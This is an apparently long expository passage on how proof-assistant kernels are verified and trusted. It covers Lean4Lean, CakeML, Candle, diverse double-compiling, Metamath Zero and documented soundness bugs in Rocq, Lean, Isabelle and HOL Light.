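A member of `Bad` contains a function g from `Bad` to `False`. The function f takes any b in `Bad`, extracts its g, and returns g applied to b. Then f goes from `Bad` to `False`, so `mk f` is a member of `Bad`, and applying f to `mk f` gives a proof of `False`. A checker that lacks the positivity check could accept all of this without breaking any of its rules.

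Agda Core's specification also depends on the checker's own evaluator, the code that runs terms. The specification counts two terms as equal if the evaluator reduces them to the same result. An error in the evaluator would therefore also be an error in the specification, and the correctness proof would not reveal it. MetaCoq avoids this by separately specifying how terms run.

Liesnikov and Cockx plan to add termination and positivity checks and several missing features of Agda. For now, Agda Core shows that a small team can get machine-checked evidence for a checker's "yes" answers, but this evidence does not establish that the accepted theorems are true.

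### Lean4Lean

Carneiro lists testing, an independent rewrite and a machine-checked proof as ways to gain trust in a kernel, but he thinks testing works best on frequent, minor faults. His Lean4Lean project, which produced the checker lean4lean, combines the other two methods. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so Carneiro could rewrite the kernel in Lean and then prove theorems about the same code.

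Carneiro started with a complete checker, Lean4Lean, and left the proofs for later, whereas MetaCoq's team verified a checker that still lacked some features. Lean4Lean could therefore handle real libraries early on. In the 2026 version of his paper, Carneiro compared it with the official C++ kernel on a single processor thread.

| Library | Official kernel | Lean4Lean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
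| Lean's own library | 37.0 seconds | 44.6 seconds | 1.2 |
| Batteries, an extended standard library | 32.5 seconds | 45.7 seconds | 1.4 |
| Mathlib and everything it depends on | 44.5 minutes | 58.8 minutes | 1.3 |

He puts the overall slowdown at 20% to 50% and attributes it mainly to Lean's compiler and the way it represents data. An extra quarter of an hour on Mathlib is a minor delay for someone who wants to re-check a finished library.

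In a 2025 summary, Carneiro wrote that work on the kernel functions had not properly begun, but in January 2026 he presented a verification of large parts of the checker. The published paper covers the four functions through which the kernel's recursive calls pass. One infers the type of a term, one decides whether two terms are equal, and two simplify terms. For each, Carneiro proved that if it returns a positive answer on suitable input, Lean's rules support that answer. For example, if the equality function returns "true" for two well-typed terms, those terms are equal under the rules.

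The theorems give no guarantee when the checker returns "false" or stops without a result. MetaCoq's completeness theorem has no counterpart here, because no program can decide typing for all of Lean's terms. Lean's kernel therefore sometimes rejects terms that the rules allow.

Carneiro could not adopt MetaCoq's normalisation axiom either, because it is false for Lean. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand constructed a well-typed term that runs forever, and a few lines of Lean turn it into a never-ending comparison with the number 1. Lean4Lean instead reports an error when calls of its main functions are nested more than 1,000 deep. Checking all of Mathlib stays within this limit.

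**What is still missing.** The remaining gaps are substantial:

- Inductive types and primitive projections. Lean4Lean implements them fully, but Carneiro has not finished specifying what a correct inductive definition should produce.
- The function that adds a new definition or theorem to the list of accepted ones. Carneiro considers this the most significant gap, since nobody can use a kernel without it.
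- Injectivity for types, and unique typing. The correctness proof relies on them, but both are still conjectures.

The proof therefore shows that Lean4Lean checks terms correctly against a fixed list of definitions, if the conjectures hold. It would not have caught the Collatz bug, which concerned nested inductive types.

The conjectures are hard because of Lean's rule that all proofs of a proposition are equal. Applying this rule requires knowing that a term is a proof, so the definition of equality depends on typing, and typing depends on equality. MetaCoq can define equality without mentioning types, which makes its proofs much simpler but means they don't carry over directly to Lean.

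In his 2019 thesis, Carneiro tried to avoid the circularity by sorting typing arguments into levels. His proof needed the result of substituting one term for a variable in another to be at the larger of the two terms' levels, but he could only show that it was at their sum. For terms at levels 2 and 3, that means level 5 instead of level 3. The argument fails because the levels can keep growing. He still believes the conjectures are true.

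### The overflow bug

Carneiro found a soundness bug in Lean by trying to prove that a harmless-looking optimisation was correct. If a function ignores its input, the kernel can apply it without substituting anything. To check whether the function ignores its input, the kernel reads a number stored with each expression, which indicates whether the expression contains variables from outside it. The number has only 20 bits, so it can overflow if the expression is large enough.

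Lean's code did test for overflow. But when it happened, the program printed an error message and continued with the value 0, which meant "no variables". That was the worst possible value, because it told the kernel to skip substitutions that it needed to make. Carneiro used a similar fault in how Lean stores universe levels to show that the bug was exploitable:

1. Start with a variable u that stands for a universe level, and wrap it in max(0, …) 2²⁴ times, or about 16.8 million times. The result still has the value u.
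2. The stored number overflows, so Lean treats the expression as if it contained no variable.
3. Replacing u with 0 or with 1 therefore appears to give the same expression. But the value is 0 in one case and 1 in the other, so universe 0 and universe 1 become equal.
4. Universe 0 contains the propositions, and universe 1 contains types such as the natural numbers. If the two are equal, the natural numbers count as a proposition and 0 and 1 count as two proofs of it. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so 0 = 1.

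Hardly anyone would write such an expression by accident or think to test one. Carneiro found the overflow because a proof has to cover every expression, however large.

Lean's developers responded by making the program crash when the number overflows. This stops the attack but leaves a problem for the verification. One can still prove inside Lean that the stored number is always below 2²⁰, so the number can't be right for every expression. The correctness proof needs it to be right, and therefore currently relies on an assumption that Carneiro calls unsound. The expressions that make the assumption false can't occur in a running checker, but this can't be proved inside Lean. Until someone fixes the problem, the proof is strong evidence about the code it covers, but not a finished theorem.

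### Why a port inherits mistakes

Lean4Lean is a close translation of the C++ kernel, so it tends to lack any check that the original lacks. The two programs also share the code for their expression data type, including the stored number that overflowed. Re-checking a proof with Lean4Lean would therefore probably not have exposed the overflow bug, which only the attempt to verify Lean4Lean revealed.

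The similarity helps verification, though. Carneiro found that the C++ kernel shares most of the bugs and oddities he came across in Lean4Lean, because both programs perform the same steps in the same order. A proof about Lean4Lean's method is therefore also evidence about the official kernel. A proof about an independently designed checker would be weaker evidence, although such a checker would be more likely to catch the official kernel's mistakes. Carneiro has said he would like Lean4Lean to replace the C++ kernel, in which case the proof would apply to the official kernel directly.

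Lean4Lean differs from the C++ kernel it was ported from in at least one important way. Both kernels calculate sums with fast built-in arithmetic instead of unfolding the definition of addition, but only Lean4Lean first checks that the definition describes addition. If someone replaced Lean's basic library with one that defined addition as multiplication, fast arithmetic would give 2 + 3 = 5 and the definition would give 6. Carneiro calls the omission technically unsound, although Lean doesn't support replacing that library. He noticed it because the proof depended on the two methods agreeing.

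### Whether it is circular to verify Rocq in Rocq

Rocq's official kernel checked the proof that MetaCoq's checker is correct, and Lean's official kernel checked the proofs about Lean4Lean. Either kernel could therefore have accepted a wrong correctness proof if it was faulty or its logic was inconsistent, which is also the objection to HOL Light's self-verification.

The objection is right about the logic, and MetaCoq's researchers accept it. They assume that the rules are sound and prove only that a program follows them. Evidence for the rules has to come from elsewhere. Sozeau points out that a type theory with n universes can at best be proved consistent in one with n + 1, so moving to a stronger theory never removes the need to trust something. Models in set theory at least base that trust on axioms that mathematicians have studied for a century.

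Bugs in the official kernel are less of a threat. Harrison's argument from coincidence is convincing here because people wrote these proofs in good faith over many years, but it would be weaker for a proof that an AI system produced and nobody read.

Independent checkers can reduce the remaining doubt. For example, nanoda, which is not a port of Lean's official kernel, could re-check the Lean4Lean proofs as it can other exported Lean proofs. Independent checking is weaker for Rocq, because coqchk reuses the official kernel's code and MetaRocq's checker cannot yet handle the standard library.

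Lennon-Bertrand's work suggests a way to avoid part of the circularity. Injectivity does not imply that a logic is consistent, so Gödel's theorem does not prevent a weaker logic from proving injectivity. In principle, researchers could therefore prove in a simpler system that a Rocq checker's "equal" answers follow the rules, and sceptics could believe that proof without trusting Rocq's full logic or its kernel. Proving that the checker always answers would still require the stronger logic.

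Readers don't have to trust the proofs to confirm the bugs that these projects have found. Carneiro found the overflow bug when he failed to prove a theorem, and anyone could check it by reading the code for the stored number.

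## From source code to running program: trusting trust, CakeML and Candle

Anyone can read a kernel's source code, but a computer runs machine instructions that a compiler produced from it. If the compiler changes what the program does, a kernel with correct source code can still accept a false theorem.

### A fault that no source code shows

Developers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles and use the current version to build the next one. In 1974 Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who were evaluating the security of the Multics operating system, pointed out that an attacker could exploit this by inserting malicious code that copies itself into every later version of the compiler.

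Ken Thompson made the problem famous in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). In the attack he described, the attacker alters a compiler in two ways. When it compiles the login program, it adds a backdoor. When it compiles a new copy of the compiler, it adds both alterations to the copy. The attacker then removes the alterations from the compiler's source code. The source is now clean, but anyone who rebuilds the compiler with the altered copy gets another altered copy.

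*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010; first published in 2005) reports that Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed. He had also altered the disassembler, which they could have used to inspect the machine code. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code.

An attacker targeting a proof assistant would choose the kernel instead of the login program. The altered compiler might make the kernel's equality check return "equal" on one unusual pattern. A reader could compare all 700 lines of HOL Light's kernel with the rules of the logic and find nothing wrong. A machine-checked proof about the source code would also remain correct, but it would not apply to the compiled program.

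An independent checker in another language makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to alter two compilers. But compilers can share parts. The standard Rust compiler and the C++ compiler Clang both generate machine code with the LLVM library, so a Rust checker such as nanoda and a C++ kernel compiled with Clang would both depend on LLVM.

Wheeler explains why the obvious defences fail:

- **Rebuilding the compiler from clean source.** The altered compiler does the rebuilding, so it inserts the alterations again.
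- **Reading the machine code.** Modern compilers are too large and change too often for people to do this.
- **Comparing the output of two compilers.** Two honest compilers produce different machine code from the same source, so a difference proves nothing.
- **Using an interpreted language.** The interpreter is itself a program that some compiler produced.

### Diverse double-compiling

Diverse double-compiling makes the comparison between two compilers informative. Henry Spencer described the method briefly online in 1998, and Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked it out in detail and tested it. In his largest test, he checked an executable of the widely used C compiler GCC (version 3.0.4), using Intel's compiler icc as the second, trusted compiler. The test worked as follows.

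1. Use the GCC executable to compile GCC's own source code, and confirm that the result is identical to the executable. An altered compiler would pass this test too. It only shows that the build is repeatable.
2. Compile the same source code with icc. The result is a second GCC. Its machine instructions differ from those of the first, because icc chose them, but it should behave in the same way.
3. Use this second GCC to compile the source code once more. The result is a third GCC.
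4. Compare the third GCC with the original executable, bit by bit.

The files should match because the original GCC and the second GCC are translations of the same source code. Wheeler illustrates this with a program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two C compilers will translate it into different instructions, but both translations print 4. Here the program is GCC and its output is another compiler, so two faithful translations of GCC should produce the same compiler.

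If the original executable contained Thompson's alterations, icc would presumably not add them to the second GCC. The third GCC would then lack them too, so it would differ from the original.

Wheeler's two GCC files matched only after he fixed the build process. GCC's build instructions copied one library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it, so the finished program contained code generated by two compilers. The executable also contained the name of its build directory, so he had to use the same name each time.

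He had similar trouble with tcc, a small C compiler that he tested with GCC as the trusted compiler. The files differed because tcc mishandled some 8-bit numbers and left two bytes of certain constants unset. They matched once he patched both faults. In a third test he used two Lisp compilers, including one that its author had deliberately corrupted. Both could reproduce themselves, but double-compiling produced differing lines, which showed that the corrupted compiler was looking for a login program.

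**What a match proves.** Wheeler wrote the argument in first-order logic and had the automated prover Prover9 derive the conclusions. If the two files match and certain assumptions hold, the executable corresponds to its source code. He also proved that the files always match under normal conditions, including that nobody has tampered with the executable. A mismatch therefore means that at least one assumption is false, though someone still has to find out which. The main assumptions are:

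- The trusted compiler, the machine it runs on and the comparison program contain nothing that affects this particular build. They may contain other malicious code.
- The trusted compiler handles every language feature in the source code as the source requires. icc could not easily compile GCC 3.4.4, 4.0.4 or 4.1.2, which is partly why Wheeler used an older version.
- The compiler described by the source code always gives the same output for the same input.

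Knight and Leveson's experiment found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replies that this doesn't undermine the test, because two teams can easily make the same mistake but are extremely unlikely to write the same self-copying attack by accident. An attacker would have to alter both compilers on purpose. Repeating the test with a third or fourth compiler would force the attacker to alter those as well.

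A match does not show that the source code is free of malicious code. An attacker could put malicious code into one version of the compiler's source and remove it from the next. The executable would keep the changes, and a reader who examined only the latest source would miss them. Wheeler therefore recommends running the test on every release before using that release to build another.

A proof assistant's maintainers could apply the method to the compiler that builds their kernel and then rebuild the kernel with the tested executable. This would rule out a hidden alteration in the compiler, as long as people had also reviewed the compiler's source. It would not rule out ordinary bugs, because a compiler that matches its source can still translate programs wrongly.

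### How CakeML compiles itself inside the logic

Researchers translated HOL Light's kernel functions into CakeML, a precisely defined dialect of ML. CakeML's developers proved its compiler correct in HOL4, but the compiler is also a program, so Thompson's problem arises again. The memoir *Michael John Caldwell Gordon (FRS 1994), 28 February 1948 -- 22 August 2017* (2018) poses it as the question of which compiler translates the verified compiler into machine code.

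CompCert is a C compiler that its developers verified in Rocq, but building it relies on the unverified OCaml compiler. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) describe the process in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. A tool translates the verified functions into OCaml code, developers add handwritten OCaml code, and the OCaml compiler translates the whole program. Errors in either the tool or the OCaml compiler could make CompCert produce wrong code despite the proof in Rocq. The tool also sometimes has to switch off OCaml's type checking, because OCaml cannot express all of Rocq's types. Monniaux and Boulmé think a subtle error in the tool is unlikely, and they know of none that would make CompCert miscompile a program.

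CakeML's developers avoided this step by running the compiler inside HOL4:

1. They write the compiler as a mathematical function in HOL4. Call it `compile`. It takes a CakeML program and returns a list of bytes, the machine code.
2. They prove that, for every program, running those bytes gives only results that CakeML's definition allows.
3. A tool in HOL4 turns the function `compile` into a CakeML program P and proves that P calculates the same function.
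4. HOL4 works out `compile P` by logical inference. The outcome is a theorem of the form `compile P = B`, where B is one particular list of bytes.
5. The theorem from step 2 holds for every program, so it holds for P. Therefore B behaves like P, and P calculates `compile`.

B is a machine-code version of the verified compiler, and it comes with a proof that it is one. No other compiler translated it, so it could not inherit a hidden alteration from an earlier compiler binary in the usual way. CakeML's developers call this process bootstrapping the compiler inside the logic.

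In *CakeML*, Kumar, Myreen and colleagues proved the result for an interactive system, in which a user types a command and the program prints the answer. Their theorem guarantees that, in their model of x86-64 processors, CakeML's definition permits everything the system prints. It covers every step from reading the text of a command to running the machine code.

The generated machine code includes its own runtime system, the code that manages memory and provides basic operations while a program runs. *The verified CakeML compiler backend* describes a runtime with a verified garbage collector, which frees memory that the program no longer needs, and a verified library for arithmetic on large numbers. Lean's kernel depends on an unverified library for the same arithmetic. The part of the compiler that the paper covers passes each program through 12 intermediate languages, so that each proof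 only has to cover a small change.

A correct program can still run out of memory. According to *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), the theorem for Pancake, a device-driver language that shares the lower part of CakeML's compiler, guarantees that the machine code has the same input and output as the source program if it has enough stack space. It is inconvenient when a proof checker stops early, but this does not produce a false theorem.

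Several things remain in CakeML's trusted base:

| What remains | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| HOL4 | Its kernel accepts a wrong correctness proof |
| The definition of CakeML | It permits behaviour that programmers don't expect |
| The model of the processor | A real processor behaves differently |
| The loader and operating system | They change the bytes on the way into memory, or interfere with the running program |
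| The hardware | It miscalculates |

The HOL4 row shows that a weaker form of Thompson's problem remains. CakeML's developers run HOL4 on Poly/ML, an ML system that nobody has verified in this way. Malicious code in Poly/ML would have to make HOL4 accept a false theorem about one specific list of bytes, which is much harder than adding a backdoor to a login program. It would also be easier to detect, because others can rerun the proof on another system. An ordinary kernel, by contrast, depends on its compiler every time it runs.

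Rebuilding CakeML and its proofs takes significant computing resources, so the developers also publish prebuilt copies. Someone who downloads a copy has to trust that it contains the bytes in the theorem, or compare it with a copy that someone else built.

Myreen (2021), in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*, mentions that some of the project's programs have proofs that extend to the hardware. These proofs replace the assumption that a processor matches its model with an assumption about a more detailed description of the hardware, but they cannot rule out a manufacturing fault.

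Diverse double-compiling takes far less work than the CakeML proof and applies to compilers that people already use, but it shows only that an executable matches its source. The CakeML theorem also shows that the compiler translates programs correctly, although it covers only one family of languages and took years to prove.

### Candle

Harrison's 2006 verification of HOL Light covered a model of its kernel, but the real kernel runs in OCaml. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) describes two features of OCaml that could defeat the kernel's protection. One, known as object magic, lets a program bypass the type system and so forge a theorem. The other let a program alter a string after creating it. HOL Light stores the name of each constant as a string, with "T" for true and "F" for false, so a program could take the proved theorem "T" and overwrite the letter to get the theorem "F". OCaml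 has since made strings unchangeable by default.

Candle is a clone of HOL Light that runs on CakeML. It contains the verified compiler, which translates each command as the user enters it, so users can write their own tactics in ML, as in HOL Light. Those tactics run in the same program as the kernel, so Candle's layered proof has to cover everything such code could do.

| Layer | What the developers proved |
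|---|---|
| Logic | The rules lead only from true statements to true statements, in every model |
| Kernel functions | Each function returns only theorems that the rules allow |
| Kernel code | The CakeML version of each function gives the same results |
| User code | Whatever the user enters, only the kernel's functions can create a theorem |
| Machine code | The running program behaves as the CakeML program should |

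Suppose Candle prints the theorem "p ∧ q implies q ∧ p". The machine-code layer guarantees that the CakeML program would also have printed it. The user-code layer guarantees that a kernel function created the theorem, and the two kernel layers guarantee that it follows by the rules of the logic. The top layer then guarantees that it is true in every model. HOL Light relies on OCaml's type system for the guarantee about user code, which Candle has as a proved theorem.

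*Candle* (2025) combines the layers to prove that any statement the running machine code exports as a theorem is valid in higher-order logic, meaning true in every model. Like the earlier soundness proof for HOL Light's kernel, this does not establish that the axioms have a model, so Gödel's limit remains. The developers also carried out the proof in HOL4, so Candle's trusted base includes everything in CakeML's.

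Candle's developers added a kernel function that carries out a whole calculation in one call, avoiding HOL Light's slow, step-by-step calculations. *Fast, Verified Computation for Candle*, a paper listed on CakeML's page *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, describes the function. The designers of Lean and Rocq also enlarged their kernels to speed up calculation, but Candle's developers extended the correctness proof to cover the new function.

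Candle's developers wanted it to feel as similar to HOL Light as possible, and it accepts the same variant of OCaml's syntax, but they still had to patch some of HOL Light's files to make them run, according to CakeML's notes on the source code. Candle's soundness theorem doesn't cover an old HOL Light proof until someone runs that proof in Candle. Candle can't check proofs from Lean or Rocq.

### Metamath Zero's separate process

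Most proof assistants run the kernel in the same process as the rest of the program, so the two share memory. Carneiro (2019), in *Metamath Zero*, objects to this for kernels in languages such as C++. If any part of a C++ program writes past the end of an array, for example, the language no longer guarantees anything about the rest of the run, so a bug far outside the kernel could change the kernel's data. Anyone relying on a kernel of 20,000 lines therefore has to worry about all the other code as well.

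Candle deals with this by proving that no user code can interfere with the kernel. Carneiro's plan is simpler and puts the checker in a process of its own:

1. A person writes the axioms and the theorems to prove in a readable text file, which contains no proofs.
2. Any software, however unreliable, produces a binary file with the proofs.
3. A small verifier starts as a separate program, reads both files, and reports success only if the proofs establish the theorems in the text file.

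The operating system keeps other programs out of the verifier's memory. Carneiro admits most operating systems provide ways around this barrier, so he has to assume nobody uses them. Users must also trust the verifier and the readable file. Lean's comparator tool similarly uses a trusted statement file and checks outside the sandbox, though nobody has proved its parts correct down to machine code.

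Because the verifier is a complete program, Carneiro can state its correctness for the executable file itself, with no compiler in between. He wrote a formal model of x86-64, for which about 25 kinds of instruction were enough. The plan is to prove two theorems about the executable:

- It finishes on every input.
- If it reports success, the text file is well formed and every theorem in it is provable from its axioms.

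The paper states both theorems but does not prove them. In 2019 Carneiro had finished only the groundwork, about 1,000 theorems of logic and arithmetic. Metamath Zero at the time consisted of a detailed plan and a fast working verifier, while the CakeML project had already proved a machine-code theorem.

The verifier is fast because the proof file spells out every step, so it has nothing to search for. It checked a library of more than 34,000 proofs in set theory in about 0.2 seconds. Carneiro concedes that it is unfair to compare this with the hour or more that Isabelle, Coq and Lean need for their libraries, because those systems also construct the proofs, which Metamath Zero leaves to other software. Speed also has a small security benefit, since a shorter run leaves less time for a hardware fault or interference from another program.

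Carneiro's paper lists the levels at which someone could prove a checker correct. The projects discussed so far fit into his list like this:

| Lowest level covered by the proof | Example |
|---|---|
| A description of the code in the logic | Harrison's model of HOL Light |
| The source code, given a definition of the language | HOL Light's kernel in CakeML |
| The machine code, given a model of the instructions | Candle, and the plan for Metamath Zero |
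| The hardware design | Some CakeML programs |

His list ends with the process that manufactures the chip. He stopped at machine code because a proof about one chip design helps only people who own that chip, and manufacturers keep most designs secret. A proof about x86-64 instructions applies to a large share of ordinary computers, provided they follow the model.

Metamath Zero has no fixed axioms, so in principle it can accept any logic that fits its simple framework. Carneiro translated the set-theory library from Metamath, an older system with a similar logic. The paper's other translations go from Metamath Zero to HOL systems and Lean. A translation from Lean to Metamath Zero would have to write out all the calculations that Lean's kernel normally performs automatically.

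### Native evaluation in Lean

Ordinary Lean users meet the boundary between logic and compiled code when they choose the tactic `native_decide`. Suppose someone wants to prove that a large number is prime and has a Lean function that tests for primes. With the related tactic `decide`, the kernel evaluates the function according to its logical definition, which can take too long. `native_decide` works differently:

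1. Lean compiles the test into machine code.
2. It runs the machine code on the number.
3. If the answer is "true", Lean adds an axiom to that effect, and the kernel accepts the theorem because it follows from the axiom.

The theorem now depends on the Lean compiler, the runtime and any library function that the test calls. In September 2026 Trail of Bits exploited this dependence to produce the bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using a string function whose compiled code disagreed with its logical definition. The mismatch can lead to a false theorem only if a proof uses native evaluation. `decide` evaluates the logical definition instead, so a proof that uses it cannot derive the contradiction from this bug.

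The command `#print axioms flt`, where `flt` is the name of the bogus theorem, reveals the problem. It lists four axioms:

```
propext
Classical.choice
Quot.sound
flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1
```

The first three are Lean's standard axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks a member from any type that has one, and `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal in a quotient type. Much of ordinary mathematics in Lean uses all three. The fourth comes from native evaluation, and its name includes the theorem and the tactic that added it. A reader who finds such a name in the list knows that the kernel did not check the natively evaluated step.

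Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory-safety fault about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch itself five days after the report. Diverse double-compiling or a careful reading of the kernel would probably not have found the mismatch. The function had two definitions, one for the logic and one for the compiled program, and each could have been translated faithfully even though the two disagreed. CakeML's method requires a proof that the two definitions agree, and that proof would have failed at the extremely large positions where they differ.

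Rocq does not flag proofs that use its fast evaluators. Its developers built two into the kernel, a virtual machine and one that compiles to native code, so a proof can use either without adding an axiom. Monniaux and Boulmé report that both are complex and have had several critical bugs. One bug let users prove `False` with a data type that had more than 255 constructors. Lean is safer in this respect because people who distrust compiled code can identify the theorems that depend on it.

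The list of axioms doesn't reveal every problem below the source code, such as faults in the runtime. In April 2026 the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described a test of lean-zip, a file-compression program that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. The blogger had an AI agent run it on more than 105 million automatically generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code but found one in Lean's runtime.

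To store an array of n bytes, Lean's runtime requested n + 24 bytes of memory, using the extra 24 for its own records. It calculated this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum came to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes but allowed the program to write far more. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the fault, which was present in every version of Lean up to then.

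The agent also found that lean-zip could crash on a ZIP file with an enormous stated size. The fault was in the archive reader, which nobody had verified. The agent found no bugs in the verified code. The post compares these results with an earlier study of CompCert, in which random testing found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation steps.

A mathematical proof written in good faith would rarely need an array of that size. A malicious proof file is a more serious concern, because Lean runs code from the file while it constructs the proofs. Memory corruption in that process could in principle reach the kernel's data, a danger that Carneiro's separate verifier is meant to remove. If the attack succeeded, `#print axioms` could not be trusted either, since it runs in the same process.

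Checking the exported proof in a fresh process keeps the file's code away from the checker. However, lean4lean still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime because it is written in Lean, while nanoda depends on neither.

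## The record of soundness bugs

Another way to judge a kernel is by the mistakes already found in it. Adams wrote in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016) that virtually every proof assistant had been unsound in some earlier version. Developers and users found these bugs largely by hand until the end of 2025, and AI systems began searching for them at scale in 2026.

### Rocq's list of critical bugs

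The most detailed public record is *critical-bugs.md*, a file that the developers of Coq, now called Rocq, keep with the source code. A typical entry gives the affected component and versions, who found the bug, when someone fixed it, and how likely a user was to trigger it by accident. The copy that came with Coq 8.20 in 2024 covers bugs since version 8.0. It has 56 entries: 49 fixed bugs, six unfixed ones, and one that probably nobody could have exploited.

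| Part of the system | Fixed bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion machines, which run terms to compare them | 19 | Two constructors of a type count as the same |
| Universes | 7 | The kernel confuses a universe two levels up with one a level up |
| Typing rules, including the guard checker | 6 | The guard checker loses track of which variable is which |
| Axioms in the libraries | 6 | A wrong rule for comparing floating-point numbers |
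| Module system | 5 | Compiled files omit universe constraints |
| Primitive projections | 3 | A record type can refer to itself without the guard checker allowing for it |
| Other | 3 | The system doesn't report that a user switched off a safety check |

Two kinds of bug are more common than the headings suggest. Universe errors also appear under modules, typing rules, primitive projections and conversion machines, for a total of about 15. Five entries under three different headings involve the guard checker.

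Of the 19 bugs in the conversion machines, 15 affected only the virtual machine or the native-code evaluator, the two fast evaluators in Rocq's kernel. The native evaluator translates terms into OCaml, which doesn't allow a name such as `α`, so it wrote `__U03b1_` instead. But a user could also choose `__U03b1_` as a name, and the evaluator then treated the two names as the same, which was enough to confuse `True` with `False`.

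Monniaux and Boulmé repeat an estimate of one critical bug found in Coq per year. The list averages more than two, partly because it includes faults that nobody has turned into a proof of `False`.

Although the separate checker coqchk shares code with the kernel, the developers recorded it as unaffected by 23 of the 49 fixed bugs, usually because it has neither of the fast evaluators. In 2014 the developer Enrico Tassi found the missing universe constraints, one of the bugs a user could have exploited by mistake, by running coqchk on a large mathematics library.

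### One change, four bugs

Four of the entries come from a single change to Coq in May 2006, which introduced template polymorphism. This feature reuses one definition at several universe levels. The kernel has to track which universes must be smaller than which others. If it omits one of these constraints, a user may be able to fit a universe inside itself and derive a contradiction similar to Russell's paradox.

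In 2011, developers fixed one such bug, which arose when two parameters of a type shared a universe level. In 2014 they fixed an error in how the new code decided what a proof may do with an inductive type. Gaëtan Gilbert later discovered that the 2011 fix covered only a special case and that the kernel could lose constraints in other ways. Two colleagues fixed the general problem in August 2019, and Gilbert closed another gap that November, 13 years after the original change.

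### The constructor bug from start to finish

Coq users could once prove `False` by defining a data type with too many constructors, a bug that followed the usual course. A type for the days of the week has seven constructors, one for each day. Coq's virtual machine gives each constructor a number, but it did not check that the numbers stayed different, so two constructors could get the same number once a type had more than about 255. The machine probably stored the number in a single byte, which would explain the limit.

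Suppose constructors c and d share a number. A proof of `False` could then go like this:

1. Define a function f that returns the proposition `True` for c and `False` for every other constructor.
2. Ask the virtual machine to evaluate f(d). It mistakes d for c and answers `True`.
3. `True` has a trivial proof, so the kernel accepts that proof as a proof of f(d).
4. By the definition of f, f(d) is `False`, so the kernel has accepted a proof of `False`.

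The bug was introduced in version 8.1, released in early 2007, and remained for about eight years. Maxime Dénès and Pierre-Marie Pédrot found it. Benjamin Grégoire fixed the main version in late March 2015 and versions 8.2 to 8.4 by 1 April, and Hugo Herbelin fixed 8.1 in November. The developers kept the exploit as a test, as they did with exploits for at least 16 of the other fixed bugs. Someone made a satirical website about the bug.

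The list doesn't link this bug to any published theorem that was later withdrawn. The bug could affect only proofs that used both the virtual machine and a type with hundreds of constructors, and ordinary mathematics rarely needs such a type. Anyone worried about an old proof could recheck it with coqchk, which has no virtual machine.

Other repairs were similarly quick once someone knew about the fault. Adams found that Coq's developers usually dealt with soundness flaws within a few weeks. In February 2018 Dénès fixed a universe error in the virtual machine, and within nine days the fix was also in three older versions. Coq 8.7.2 included the fix. The bug had affected every release since 8.5.

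### Lean's arithmetic

The first soundness bug recorded for Lean 4 also came from a calculation. In *Contradiction?*, posted on 31 January 2021, Himmel (2021) gave a one-line proof of `False` that worked in a nightly build, an automatic snapshot of the unfinished system. Lean defines the remainder of n divided by 0 as n, so a library theorem gave 1 mod 0 = 1. But the kernel computed remainders with fast C code that returned 0, and the two results together prove that 1 = 0.

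The printout of axioms showed nothing unusual. Carneiro identified the faulty line seven minutes after Himmel's message, and soon found the same mistake in the code for large numbers. De Moura uploaded a fix less than 11 hours after the first message. The bug resembles the string mismatch that Trail of Bits later found. In this case, though, the kernel itself used the faulty code, so the user didn't need `native_decide` to trigger the bug.

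In 2022 another bug in large-number arithmetic let a false proof past the official kernel, but nanoda rejected it. A second checker is most useful in such cases if it does its own arithmetic. Lean's kernel uses the GMP library for large numbers, and Violeta Hernández asked in an online discussion whether "GMP is correct" was in effect an axiom of Lean (Meiburg, Hernández and Böving, 2025). Henrik Böving answered that an error in GMP might well let someone prove `False` to the official kernel, but that a checker without GMP could still catch it.

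Tools that report what a proof depends on have had bugs too. Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, wrote a function that reads a random byte and returns "true" half the time. He had Lean run the compiled function twice, once to prove that its value is false and once to prove that it is true. Both proofs succeed in a quarter of attempts, and together they prove `False`. Lean reported that the result depended on no axioms, although it depended on compiled code. Carneiro proposed making this use of compiled code an axiom so that it would appear in Lean's report.

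Rocq has had three bugs in which its own report did not show that a user had disabled a check. Two were still unfixed in version 8.20, but coqchk rejects the affected files.

### Isabelle, HOL Light and Mizar

Isabelle's best-known soundness bug concerned overloading, its feature for defining one constant type by type. This goes wrong if the definitions run in a circle. For example:

- Declare a truth value c without defining it yet.
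- Define a type T whose members correspond to the values `True` and c.
- Now define c as the statement "T has at least two members".

If c is true, then `True` and c are the same value, so T has only one member and c is false. If c is false, the two values differ, so T has two members and c is true. Either way there is a contradiction, even though each definition looks harmless.

Adams recounts that Isabelle's developers changed the rules for overloading after someone found an inconsistency in Isabelle2005. Ondřej Kunčar found another inconsistency in Isabelle2013-2, and the developers corrected it in Isabelle2014. As with template polymorphism in Coq, the earlier repair had missed some of the ways the feature could fail. Kunčar and Popescu's consistency proof was more thorough because it considered the feature as a whole.

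For HOL Light, Adams focused on weaknesses in the protection around the kernel. His version of the mutable-string attack changes a letter and later restores it, so someone inspecting the finished session would find no sign of the attack.

Adams also altered an excerpt from Flyspeck, the project that formally proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. The altered script makes HOL Light accept a false trigonometric formula, with a fourth power where there should be a square. Adams challenged his readers to work out how and gave the solution later in the paper. He altered the script to show that the attack was possible, and he didn't accuse anyone at Flyspeck of using it.

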